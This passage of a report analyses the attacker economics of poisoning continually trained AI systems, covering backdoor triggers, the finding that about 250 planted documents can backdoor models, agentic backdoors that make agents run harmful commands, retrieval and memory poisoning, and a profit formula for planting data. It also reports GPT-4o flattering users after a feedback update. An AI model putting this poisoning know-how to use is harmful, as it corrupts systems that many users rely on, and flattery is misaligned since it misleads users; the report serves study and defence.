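# The attacker economics of poisoning continually trained AI systems

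## How AI systems that keep training can be poisoned

Data poisoning means planting data in a training set so that the resulting AI model behaves as the attacker wants. It is possible wherever a model learns from material that outsiders can write, and it is an ongoing concern for systems that keep training after their release. Spam filters retrain on the mail people receive, online shops adjust their recommendations to the latest clicks, and chatbot companies gather new web pages and user conversations for each new version. An attacker can publish a page, post a rating or press a feedback button, many times if necessary, and wait for the next round of training, without breaking into the company that runs the system.

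Such an attack can work and still not be worth the money. Its profit depends on what the planted data costs, how much of it reaches the model, how long the effect lasts and what the attacker can earn in that time.

### How a model learns and keeps learning

A machine-learning model contains many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the model an example, compares the model's output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Over many examples, the weights come to reflect the patterns in the data, including any that someone put there on purpose.

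A simple spam filter learns from word counts. If the word "invoice" appears in 20 of 1,000 known spam messages and 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones, it is five times as common in legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as a sign that a message is harmless. Each time users mark new messages as spam, the counts change, and so does the way the filter classifies messages. A recommender, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, learns in much the same way from its users' clicks, purchases and ratings.

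Chatbots are built on large language models. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given some text, it assigns a likelihood to each possible next word. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fits those likelihoods to a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that its models do not store text as a database would and cannot access the training data afterwards. Deleting a planted page therefore does not undo any influence it has already had on a model's weights.

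A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a better one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. They then have it write answers to many prompts, score the answers with reward signals for correctness, safety and how much users like them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

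Developers keep training AI models after launch. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within about a year of its release in May 2024, each with new post-training. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model using signals from user interactions and produces a new version every five hours. Full pretraining runs are rarer because they cost far more, so new web text mostly enters training with a new model generation. The term "continual training" covers all of these updates, whether they come hours or a model generation apart, and an attacker who fails at one can try again at the next.

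### Where outsiders' data comes in

Outsiders' data reaches these systems through web crawls, feedback and usage logs, and shared datasets. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, draws on all three.

Anthropic's crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, gathered material for that model from March 2024 until July 2026, the month of release. It does not access pages behind passwords or paywalls, which may tilt the collection towards pages that anyone can put up. The complete training set holds more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for people to read through, but planted text must still get past automatic checks. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text through crawling, text extraction and quality filtering, and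 counts it as included only if it survives all three steps.

Feedback and usage logs come from the people who use the product. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when users allow it, or when they press a feedback button or report a bug. An OpenAI update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed how strongly this data can affect a model, even without an attacker. The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside several other changes. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had held such behaviour in check, and that the click data likely made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's standard evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had both looked good. OpenAI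 completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. The fault was conspicuous, and a subtler one, such as a slight preference for one brand of running shoe, would probably have lasted longer.

Shared datasets are collections that developers download ready-made. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, together with datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace, two sites where people share code, data and models. A poisoned contribution to a popular collection can reach every developer who uses it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, points out that some publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, so whoever later controls a listed address controls what the next downloader receives from it. Developers also buy post-training examples from outside contractors.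 An attacker could infiltrate these contractors too, although according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the practical feasibility of doing so is less well studied.

It is often unclear how much each channel contributes to a given model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but when enforcement began, the Irish research group AIAL could assess only 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). These gaps hamper outside researchers and presumably also attackers, who have to guess which of their pages a developer will use.

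### Tay and other early cases

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay imitated the casual speech of young Americans and adapted to its conversations as they happened. In less than 24 hours users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down. Vassilev and colleagues count Tay as the first real-world poisoning attack.

According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), users reportedly got some of Tay's offensive tweets by asking it to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. Tay composed other replies itself. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability but did not disclose what the vulnerability was. Tay is therefore good evidence that a crowd will quickly organise to corrupt a public system, but weaker evidence about poisoned training.

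Two less famous cases fit the definition better. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam classifier so that their later malicious mail would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service came to misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in all these incidents the attackers created the poisoned data after the system's release and relied on the system continuing to update. They also consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. Their list of documented cases is short, but this may be because successful attacks go unnoticed, so it is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

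### What attackers want from it

Some attackers want to make a model worse in general. Suppose someone sends 400 spam messages that all contain "invoice" to users of the word-counting filter, and the users mark them as spam. The word now appears in 420 of 1,400 spam messages, or 30 per cent, against 10 per cent of honest ones. The filter therefore starts to treat "invoice" as a sign of spam rather than of legitimate mail, and blocks real invoices. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an activist campaign to make chatbots useless with the same approach. This kind of damage is comparatively easy to spot because it lowers the accuracy figures that developers already monitor.

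A backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, is harder to find. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early demonstration from 2017, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists subtler triggers, such as imperceptible visual patterns, particular words and writing styles.

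Backdoors are possible partly because large neural networks have enough spare capacity to memorise odd examples without losing much performance on normal ones, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. A developer whose tests don't include the trigger will see nothing wrong with the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as training sets grow. If so, a large volume of clean data offers little protection. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether text planted on the web before pretraining can cause a deployed AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through software, to take a harmful action even after all later training.

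Other attackers want to change what a system tells people about one product, person or claim. They need no trigger, because they want the effect to reach everyone who asks, and they have every reason to leave the model's other behavior unchanged. They might use fake accounts to post false ratings on a shop's recommender. With chatbots, publishing the right page can be enough. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) recalls a BBC journalist who made up a claim that he was a champion hot dog eater and got ChatGPT to repeat it to other users. Of all the attackers' aims, this one has the most obvious commercial use. A chatbot can come to give such an answer in several ways, which differ considerably in cost and in how long the effect lasts.

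### Weights, retrieval and memory

Data poisoning, in the strict sense, changes a model's weights through its training data. Every user of that model version is exposed, whether or not the planted page still exists, and the effect can last until the developer retrains or replaces the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* warns that fixing poisoned pretraining data may require training again from scratch.

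Many chatbots also use retrieval. As Sadeddine and colleagues describe it, the system fetches documents that match the user's question, adds them to the prompt and has the model write its answer from them. A false page can therefore change the answer without changing the model's weights. The effect lasts as long as the page stays online and the search component keeps selecting it.

An assistant may also keep notes about its user from one conversation to the next, and an attacker can try to slip a false fact or an instruction into them. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) quotes David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, who warns that the assistant may act on such an entry weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. The entry affects only that user's assistant.

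News reports often call all of this "poisoning". AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so the incident doesn't show that anyone altered a model's weights. Underhill's *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (2026) borrows a marketing term, generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means publishing content to change what AI assistants say or recommend. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* suggests that companies permanently keep whatever their chatbots take in from the web, and that it ends up in the training data. That seems too strong, because crawled pages are heavily filtered before a training set is finished.

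Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, objected to this habit in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a Beijing Youth Daily report on paid manipulation of AI answers. He wants people to ask first whether the problem arose during training or while the model was gathering material for an answer. In his view, most cases look more like tampering with that material than a change to the model itself. He adds that an answer can go wrong one day and recover the next, which makes such manipulation hard to prove. One check is to ask the same model the same question with web search and memory switched off. If the false claim persists, the model's weights are the most likely source.

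An attack through one route can also reach another. A page that misleads a search-equipped chatbot today may enter a crawl and help train next year's model. Lian worries about a loop in which AI-written promotional text spreads across many sites and later models retrieve it, cite it and train on it, until copies of a single source look like general agreement. An attacker might then earn two returns on one expense, although the second is much less certain.

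Evidence about one route is therefore a poor guide to what another requires of an attacker. To change the weights, an attacker must get enough text past collection and filtering and then wait for a training run, but a successful attack affects every user of the new version. A page meant for retrieval can work within days, but only if the search component ranks it above competing pages, and the attacker has to keep it there. To corrupt memory, an attacker has to target users one at a time, which makes sense only when each victim is valuable enough to justify the effort.

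Anyone who runs a system that learns from the public still has to work out which defences raise an attacker's costs enough to make poisoning unprofitable. They also have to work out how the costs and returns will change, for attackers and defenders, once AI agents can write the pages, run the accounts and inspect the data.

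## What cybercrime economics says an attack must cost and earn

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016), a Microsoft Research paper, gives the condition for profitable cybercrime as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. Failed attempts count towards the average. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, as well as the technical work.

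### The profit calculation

For data poisoning, the condition splits into quantities that researchers can measure or at least estimate:

profit = q·r·T − F − c·n/p − L

- q is the chance that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.
- r is the monthly income if it does.
- T is the number of months the effect lasts.
- F is the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once to begin, for example for software and trial runs.
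- c is the cost per placement. A placement is one attempt to put a poisoned page, comment, rating or vote where a training pipeline may collect it.
- n is the poison count, the number of poisoned examples that must be in the training set for the attack to work.
- p is the inclusion probability, the chance that one placement ends up in the final training set.
- L is the expected loss from detection, such as a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

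The formula is this report's own simplification. It covers a single model update and assumes every placement has the same cost and chance of inclusion. It also treats q as independent of n, although more poison may make success more likely.

The term n/p is the number of placements the attacker needs on average. If one placement in 20 reaches the training set and the attack requires 200 poisoned examples, the attacker has to make about 4,000 placements. Setting profit to zero and solving for c gives the break-even cost per placement, the most an attacker can pay for each one without losing money:

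break-even c = p·(q·r·T − F − L)/n

In this example with invented figures, a seller of running shoes wants a chatbot to favour one brand. The attack has a 50 per cent chance of success and would bring in $4,000 a month for six months if it worked, so the expected income is $12,000. Subtracting a fixed cost of $3,000 and an expected loss of $1,000 from detection leaves $8,000 for placements. If the attack needs 4,000 placements, the seller can spend up to $2 on each without expecting a loss.

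Suppose the developer now improves its filters. In the formula, p appears only in c·n/p, so a lower p raises the variable cost and changes nothing else. The seller's fixed cost stays at $3,000, and a successful attack is still worth as much as before. How much the better filters hurt therefore depends on what a placement costs:

| Inclusion probability | Placements needed | Profit at 50 cents each | Profit at a tenth of a cent each |
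|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | $6,000 | $7,996 |
| 2.5% | 8,000 | $4,000 | $7,992 |
| 0.5% | 40,000 | −$12,000 | $7,960 |

If each placement costs 50 cents, filters that are ten times stricter turn a good profit into a heavy loss. At a tenth of a cent, the same filters would barely reduce the profit, and the developer would have to cut the inclusion probability to one in 40,000 to remove it. If the developer instead found and corrected the bias within two months, the expected income would fall to $4,000, which only just covers the fixed cost and the expected loss, so the seller would make nothing even if placements were free.

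### What a spam campaign earned

For spam, researchers have measured several of these quantities directly. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied how many emails a spammer must send to make one sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. Storm's operators sent orders to most of the infected machines through intermediate ones. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the web links in the orders passing through. The same people received the same amount of spam, but the changed links led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

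One copy imitated an online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping basket but got an error page at checkout, and the team counted each checkout attempt as a sale. Another imitated an electronic postcard site that Storm's operators used to trick people into installing the botnet's software. The researchers replaced that software with a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it.

| Stage | Pharmacy campaign | Postcard campaign |
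|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Sales, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy campaign needed about 12.4 million emails for each sale. Mail servers rejected three quarters of the messages. About one in 7,900 of the accepted messages led to a visit, because spam filters caught many of them and people ignored others. About one visitor in 376 tried to buy something.

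The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The spammer probably kept only half, since such pharmacy sites typically paid commissions of 40 to 50 per cent. If each email counts as a placement, and fixed costs and the risk of detection are left out, the spammer would break even at about $4 per million emails. The reported market price for sending spam was a little under $80 per million. Anyone who hired a botnet for this campaign at that price would have lost money, and Kanich and colleagues calculated that delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worthwhile.

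Storm's operators still kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers think this was because the people selling the drugs also owned the botnet, so they paid to develop it but didn't pay the market price for each email. The pharmacy campaign and the campaigns that spread Storm used largely the same address lists, which supports this explanation. The team guessed that running the operation cost about as much as employing two or three good programmers.

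The researchers had handled only about 1.5 per cent of the network, so they scaled up their results to estimate the pharmacy campaign's total revenue at around $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million for a year of continuous sending. An IBM security specialist had claimed that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day". The researchers' estimate is far better founded, but it still rests on 28 sales, and they warned strongly against using their conversion rates to justify assumptions about anything else. The spam figures therefore don't show how often a poisoner would succeed. The method is more transferable. It involves counting how many attempts survive each stage and comparing the final income with the cost of all the initial attempts.

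### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Spam can be profitable despite such poor odds because sending another million emails costs very little. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) separates attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. In a scalable attack, reaching twice as many victims costs much less than twice as much. A targeted attack requires separate effort for each victim, so doubling the victims doubles the cost.

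A mass attack reaches far more people per dollar than a targeted one. If the pharmacy campaign just broke even, sending its 350 million emails cost about $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage labour on each victim could reach 386 people for the same money. In Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley concludes that as a mass attacker, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

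Personalising an attack improves its success rate, but seldom by enough to justify the effort. Herley cites an experiment on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, in which generic emails fooled 16 per cent of recipients and personalised ones 72 per cent. That 4.5-fold gain cannot make up for reaching hundreds of thousands of times fewer people. A spammer could afford to pay only a few thousandths of a cent per email for personalisation. Targeted attackers therefore need victims who are worth far more than average and whom they can recognise. Wealth suits them because it is so concentrated that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have more than the average amount, but this also means that very few people are worth a targeted attack.

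Dark Reading's *Targeted Attacks 10 Times More Profitable Than Mass Campaigns* seems to contradict Herley's argument. It reports figures from Cisco, which sells security products, showing that a targeted attack in 2011 cost five times as much as a mass attack but yielded ten times the profit. This is compatible with Herley's argument if the attackers picked their victims well. Cisco's figures call for some caution, because the company put criminals' annual income from mass email attacks at about $500 million, while the most detailed study Herley knew of put the revenue of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars. The two categories differ somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

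Poisoning a model's weights is mostly a scalable attack. The cost of placements depends on the poison count and the inclusion probability, not on the number of users. It also grows with the number of different messages the attacker wants the model to produce, since a second brand of shoe needs its own poisoned examples. Corrupting the memory of individual users' assistants is a targeted attack, and so, in effect, is a backdoor useful against only one company.

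Mass attacks are conspicuous, so they attract both defenders and competitors. They also stop scaling as soon as any step needs human effort or a payment for each victim, which is why people have long proposed a small charge on every email.

Picking targets also adds to an attack's cost, and Herley calculates how hard it can be. If one potential victim in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest. Even after decades of research, mammograms come out positive only about 14.5 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it. A poisoner looking for the few websites or accounts whose contributions reach a training set has the same problem, unless the developer publishes its sources.

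### Why many feasible attacks never happen

Researchers regularly demonstrate attacks that are then not seen in real use. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) examines this gap for ordinary internet users. In one survey it cites, 90 per cent of people shared passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users whose accounts were hijacked in a given year below 5 per cent.

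Security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. That is true for someone whom a determined attacker has singled out. But two billion people were using the internet, and there were nowhere near two billion attackers. Most attackers try one method on a large crowd and receive the average result, which Florêncio and Herley write in roughly this form:

gain = (1 − s)·Σ(aᵢ·gᵢ) − C

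Here aᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the attack, gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person, s is the share of frauds that a bank or other service stops anyway, and C is the cost of attacking the whole crowd. If most people take enough care, the attacker's total expected gain falls below C and nobody mounts the attack, so the careless minority escapes too.

Their best example concerns people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that each account holds $100, that 1 per cent of customers choose such a password, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. Only one customer in a million is then vulnerable. The attack is also so simple that others will try it, and if 100 attackers get into the same accounts, each can expect a hundredth of the money. An attacker who tries a million customers therefore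 earns $1 on average, which is far less than it costs to find out a million dogs' names.

Florêncio and Herley give five reasons why feasible attacks do not happen: the success rate may be too low, the average victim may be worth too little, rival attackers may be after the same victims, another attack may pay better, or someone else may stop the fraud before the attacker is paid. All of these have counterparts in poisoning. Most planted pages may never reach a training set, and few users may ever ask the question the attacker cares about. Sellers of rival running shoes may poison the same model, and their efforts may cancel out. A developer can withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days.

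Whether attackers poison models may depend most on whether they have better alternatives. Florêncio and Herley mention a clever way to defeat the PIN check on European payment cards. Criminals had little reason to use it because European shops also accepted American cards that had no PIN. Similarly, a company that can get into a chatbot's answers by publishing a page for it to retrieve has little reason to wait for the next model to train on that page. Demonstrations that poisoning works are therefore weak evidence that anyone will do it for money. We also can't infer much about models' resistance to poisoning from its rarity so far. If the cheaper methods stopped working, poisoning could become the best option left.

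Careless AI developers get less of this protection than careless bank customers do. An attacker must spend at least a little on each additional bank customer, but every crawler can collect the same poisoned web page at no extra cost to the attacker. An attacker who has already paid to influence a large developer's model therefore reaches less careful developers for free.

The argument also covers only attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as anyone targeting a particular victim. The users who corrupted Tay earned nothing from it, and a government that wants to spread a claim may accept a loss that would ruin a commercial attacker.

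### How criminal markets turn fixed costs into prices

An attacker can buy some of what an attack needs from other criminals. Herley describes a trade in which some criminals infect computers and sell access to them, for about $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries, while others send spam for a fee or sell stolen passwords.

This specialisation changes who pays the fixed cost. Suppose an attack tool costs $100,000 to develop. An attacker working alone has to recover all of it from one scheme, while a specialist with 500 customers can recover it by charging each of them $200, plus something for maintenance and profit. For the customer, F almost disappears and c rises, because the price of each unit includes a share of the specialist's investment. Small attackers who couldn't afford to develop the tool themselves can enter the business.

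Large attackers may still do better by owning a botnet than by renting one. If the 1.5 per cent sample studied by Kanich and colleagues was representative, the Storm botnet sent roughly 23 billion pharmacy emails in 26 days and generated perhaps $180,000 in sales. Sending those emails at the market price would have cost about $1.9 million. Kanich and colleagues took this as a sign that the market for spam delivery was not yet competitive enough to bring prices down. An attacker's cost therefore depends on how well the relevant market works, as well as on the technology.

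Cheap supplies don't guarantee a profit either. Herley reports that criminals offered stolen bank credentials for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, because passwords were plentiful and ways to cash them in were scarce. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule" to receive the stolen money and pass it on by a method that nobody can reverse. A mule can make one or two transfers before the bank notices. The number of mules therefore limits the number of thefts, and stealing more passwords only lowers the price of passwords. Herley thinks the sellers of infrastructure probably captured much of the value in cybercrime.

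A poisoner could face a similar bottleneck. Software that writes convincing pages for almost nothing lowers c for every attacker, but it doesn't create more customers for running shoes. If the scarce step is getting into the training set or making the final sale, cheap text will mostly increase competition at that step.

### When the defender has costs too

Research on machine-learning security has traditionally focused on whether an attack succeeds, and less on whether it is worth its cost. Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), treat attack and defense as a game in which both sides pay for computing. The game is in equilibrium when each side's choice is its best response to the other's. Under some conditions the equilibrium is mixed, meaning that a player does best by choosing at random between several actions, so that the opponent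 can't prepare for any one of them.

The data for the model came from tests of three types of neural network, two training procedures and four kinds of attack in many variations. These produced 300 data points that combined accuracy, resistance to attack and the computing costs of both sides. The tests also varied how much the attacker knew about the system.

They found that cheap attacks which earlier researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice can be rational. Examples include a single alteration that works on many inputs and an attack that the attacker prepares on a different model with little computation. They also concluded that defenders benefit from hiding as much as possible about the system.

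These attacks fool a finished model by altering its input rather than its training data, so the numbers don't apply to poisoning, but the reasoning does. Suppose a successful attack is worth $15,000. A method that costs $12,000 and works 80 per cent of the time breaks even on average, while one that costs $500 and works 20 per cent of the time earns an average of $2,500. Developers who test only against the most effective known attack may overlook the one that criminals would prefer.

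Keeping data sources secret could also help against poisoning, by making attackers waste effort on placing poisoned data where it won't be collected, but such secrecy is hard to reconcile with the EU's disclosure rules. Some defences don't have to be built into the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, observe that current methods for hardening models are expensive and reduce accuracy, and suggest that other design choices may avoid the risk altogether.

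### Where the comparison with spam breaks down

Spammers soon learn whether a campaign is working. Most visitors to the pharmacy site in the *Spamalytics* study arrived within 24 hours of the email, although 10 per cent took between a week and a month. A spammer can try two subject lines in the morning and drop the worse one by evening.

Someone who plants text for pretraining may wait months for the next model and never find out whether the attack worked. A website's logs may show that a crawler fetched the page, but not whether the text passed filtering. Once the model is released, the attacker can test it for the planted claim. If the model shows no sign of the claim, the attacker can't tell which stage failed, and if the model repeats it, the model may have learned it from another source.

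The lack of feedback makes poisoning more expensive than the profit formula suggests. The term n/p assumes that the attacker knows how many placements to make. In the shoe seller's case, 4,000 placements put 200 examples into the training set on average, but nearly half the time slightly fewer would get in. If each page passes or fails the filters independently, another 500 placements at 50 cents each raise the chance of reaching 200 above 95 per cent for only $250. Not knowing p costs much more. If p might be as low as 1 per cent, the seller needs 20,000 placements just to have an even chance of reaching 200 at that rate. Those cost $10,000 instead of $2,000, which turns the expected profit of $6,000 into a loss of $2,000 even if p turns out to be 5 per cent.

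A poisoner's income is also less predictable than a large spammer's. The spammer sends hundreds of millions of emails to people who decide separately whether to respond, so its income stays fairly close to the average. A poisoner may depend on a single model. If each attack has a 50 per cent chance of success, about half of such attackers get nothing back, and one with little money may not be able to afford a second try.

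Slow and uncertain results should also hold back a market in poisoning services. Someone who buys access to a thousand infected computers can check within minutes that they respond, but a customer for model poisoning would have to pay long before seeing any effect. A dishonest seller could take the money, do nothing and blame the developer's filters.

Attackers who use faster channels, such as retrieval, are closer to the spammer's position. Cursor updates its model every five hours, so someone trying to poison its user feedback might even make several attempts in a day and compare the results.

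## How much poison a model needs and how long the effect lasts

The shoe seller's profit depended on two invented figures, a poison count of 200 and an effect lasting six months. Researchers have measured both quantities in experiments, but mostly on models much smaller than commercial ones.

### The 250-document result

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough.

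The team trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, and they trained each version three times with different random seeds.

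The planted behaviour was a simple backdoor that was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly broken output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

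The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's, so the share an attacker needed fell more than twentyfold while the number of documents stayed the same. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

A second set of experiments tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. The team took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with 0.1 to 5 per cent poison. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments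 to learn the behaviour. This is unlikely to hinder a real attacker, because pages planted on the web would be scattered through the training data.

The result also held for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the language switch through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, success rose above 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

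For the Llama experiments, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86·N^(−0.86^n)

Here N is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and n is the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, a dataset 100 times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. The team warns that other formulas might fit about as well, so the curve is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

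The learning rate, a setting that determines how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. Outsiders seldom know this setting, so an attacker who wants to be reasonably sure of success has to plan for the higher number.

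### Why a fixed count matters for costs

A fixed count removes the protection that large developers would otherwise get from the size of their datasets. The table below shows the difference at the shoe seller's prices, with 50 cents per placement and one placement in 20 reaching the training set. It assumes all poisoned documents are as long as those in the 72-model experiment.

| Size of training set | Placement cost if 250 documents suffice | Placement cost if the attack needs 0.1% of tokens |
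|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | $2,500 | $71,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | $2,500 | $1.5 million |
| 10 trillion tokens | $2,500 | $60 million |

The first two rows match the smallest and largest models in the experiment. The third extrapolates to a model the size of Claude Opus 5, almost 40 times the size of the largest model the team tested. If the extrapolation holds, poisoning a model with hundreds of millions of users costs no more than poisoning an obscure one, and the potential income is far greater. The inclusion probability may differ between developers, and it affects both columns equally.

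### Where the count may be higher

A backdoor that produces gibberish has little commercial use, and it plausibly takes unusually little poison to create. Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from the clean data. The researchers also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean data they are trained on.

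*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) later found a consistent result for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. Planting a reliable backdoor took about 23 poisoned examples with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 with a 7-billion-parameter model, though the second figure comes from only three training runs.

More complex behaviour seems to need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested poison meant to make an AI agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and were each trained on 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1 per cent of the data, or roughly 500,000 short documents. The largest model ran the command for 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's own request, but for 10.5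 per cent when it was a rare string hidden in other text. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

The team then reduced the amount of poison for the rare string. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed, the success rate was 1.4 per cent. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times more poison did slightly worse, so the figure mainly shows that the attack had become very weak. The researchers did not try small amounts with the file-path trigger, which might need far fewer documents. The form of the poison also mattered. At the same volume, documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose achieved the 92.7 per cent success rate, while imitation chat transcripts achieved 3.2 per cent. The number of documents needed therefore depends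 on the planted behaviour and how the poison is written, and an attacker trying something new would have to find it by experiment.

The attack's success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Because all three models trained on the same amount of data, these results don't show whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as datasets grow.

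The shoe seller's attack is different again because it has no trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar attack. The researchers planted conversations that always favoured one product over a rival, such as one brand of printer over another, and did the same with false factual comparisons. The poisoned models tended to give a higher probability to answers favouring the planted side, including on questions they had not seen in training. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, and the researchers didn't test smaller shares for this attack.

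This gap matters because the web contains many genuine opinions about running shoes, and planted ones may have to outweigh them. If so, the number of poisoned documents needed will grow with the number of genuine pages on the subject, and promoting an unknown brand of shoe would be cheaper than changing a model's answers about a famous one. There is good evidence that simple backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned documents, but we have little reason yet to assume the same is true for the shoe seller.

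For attackers who want to make a model worse in general, the share of poison does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text. They found approximately

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

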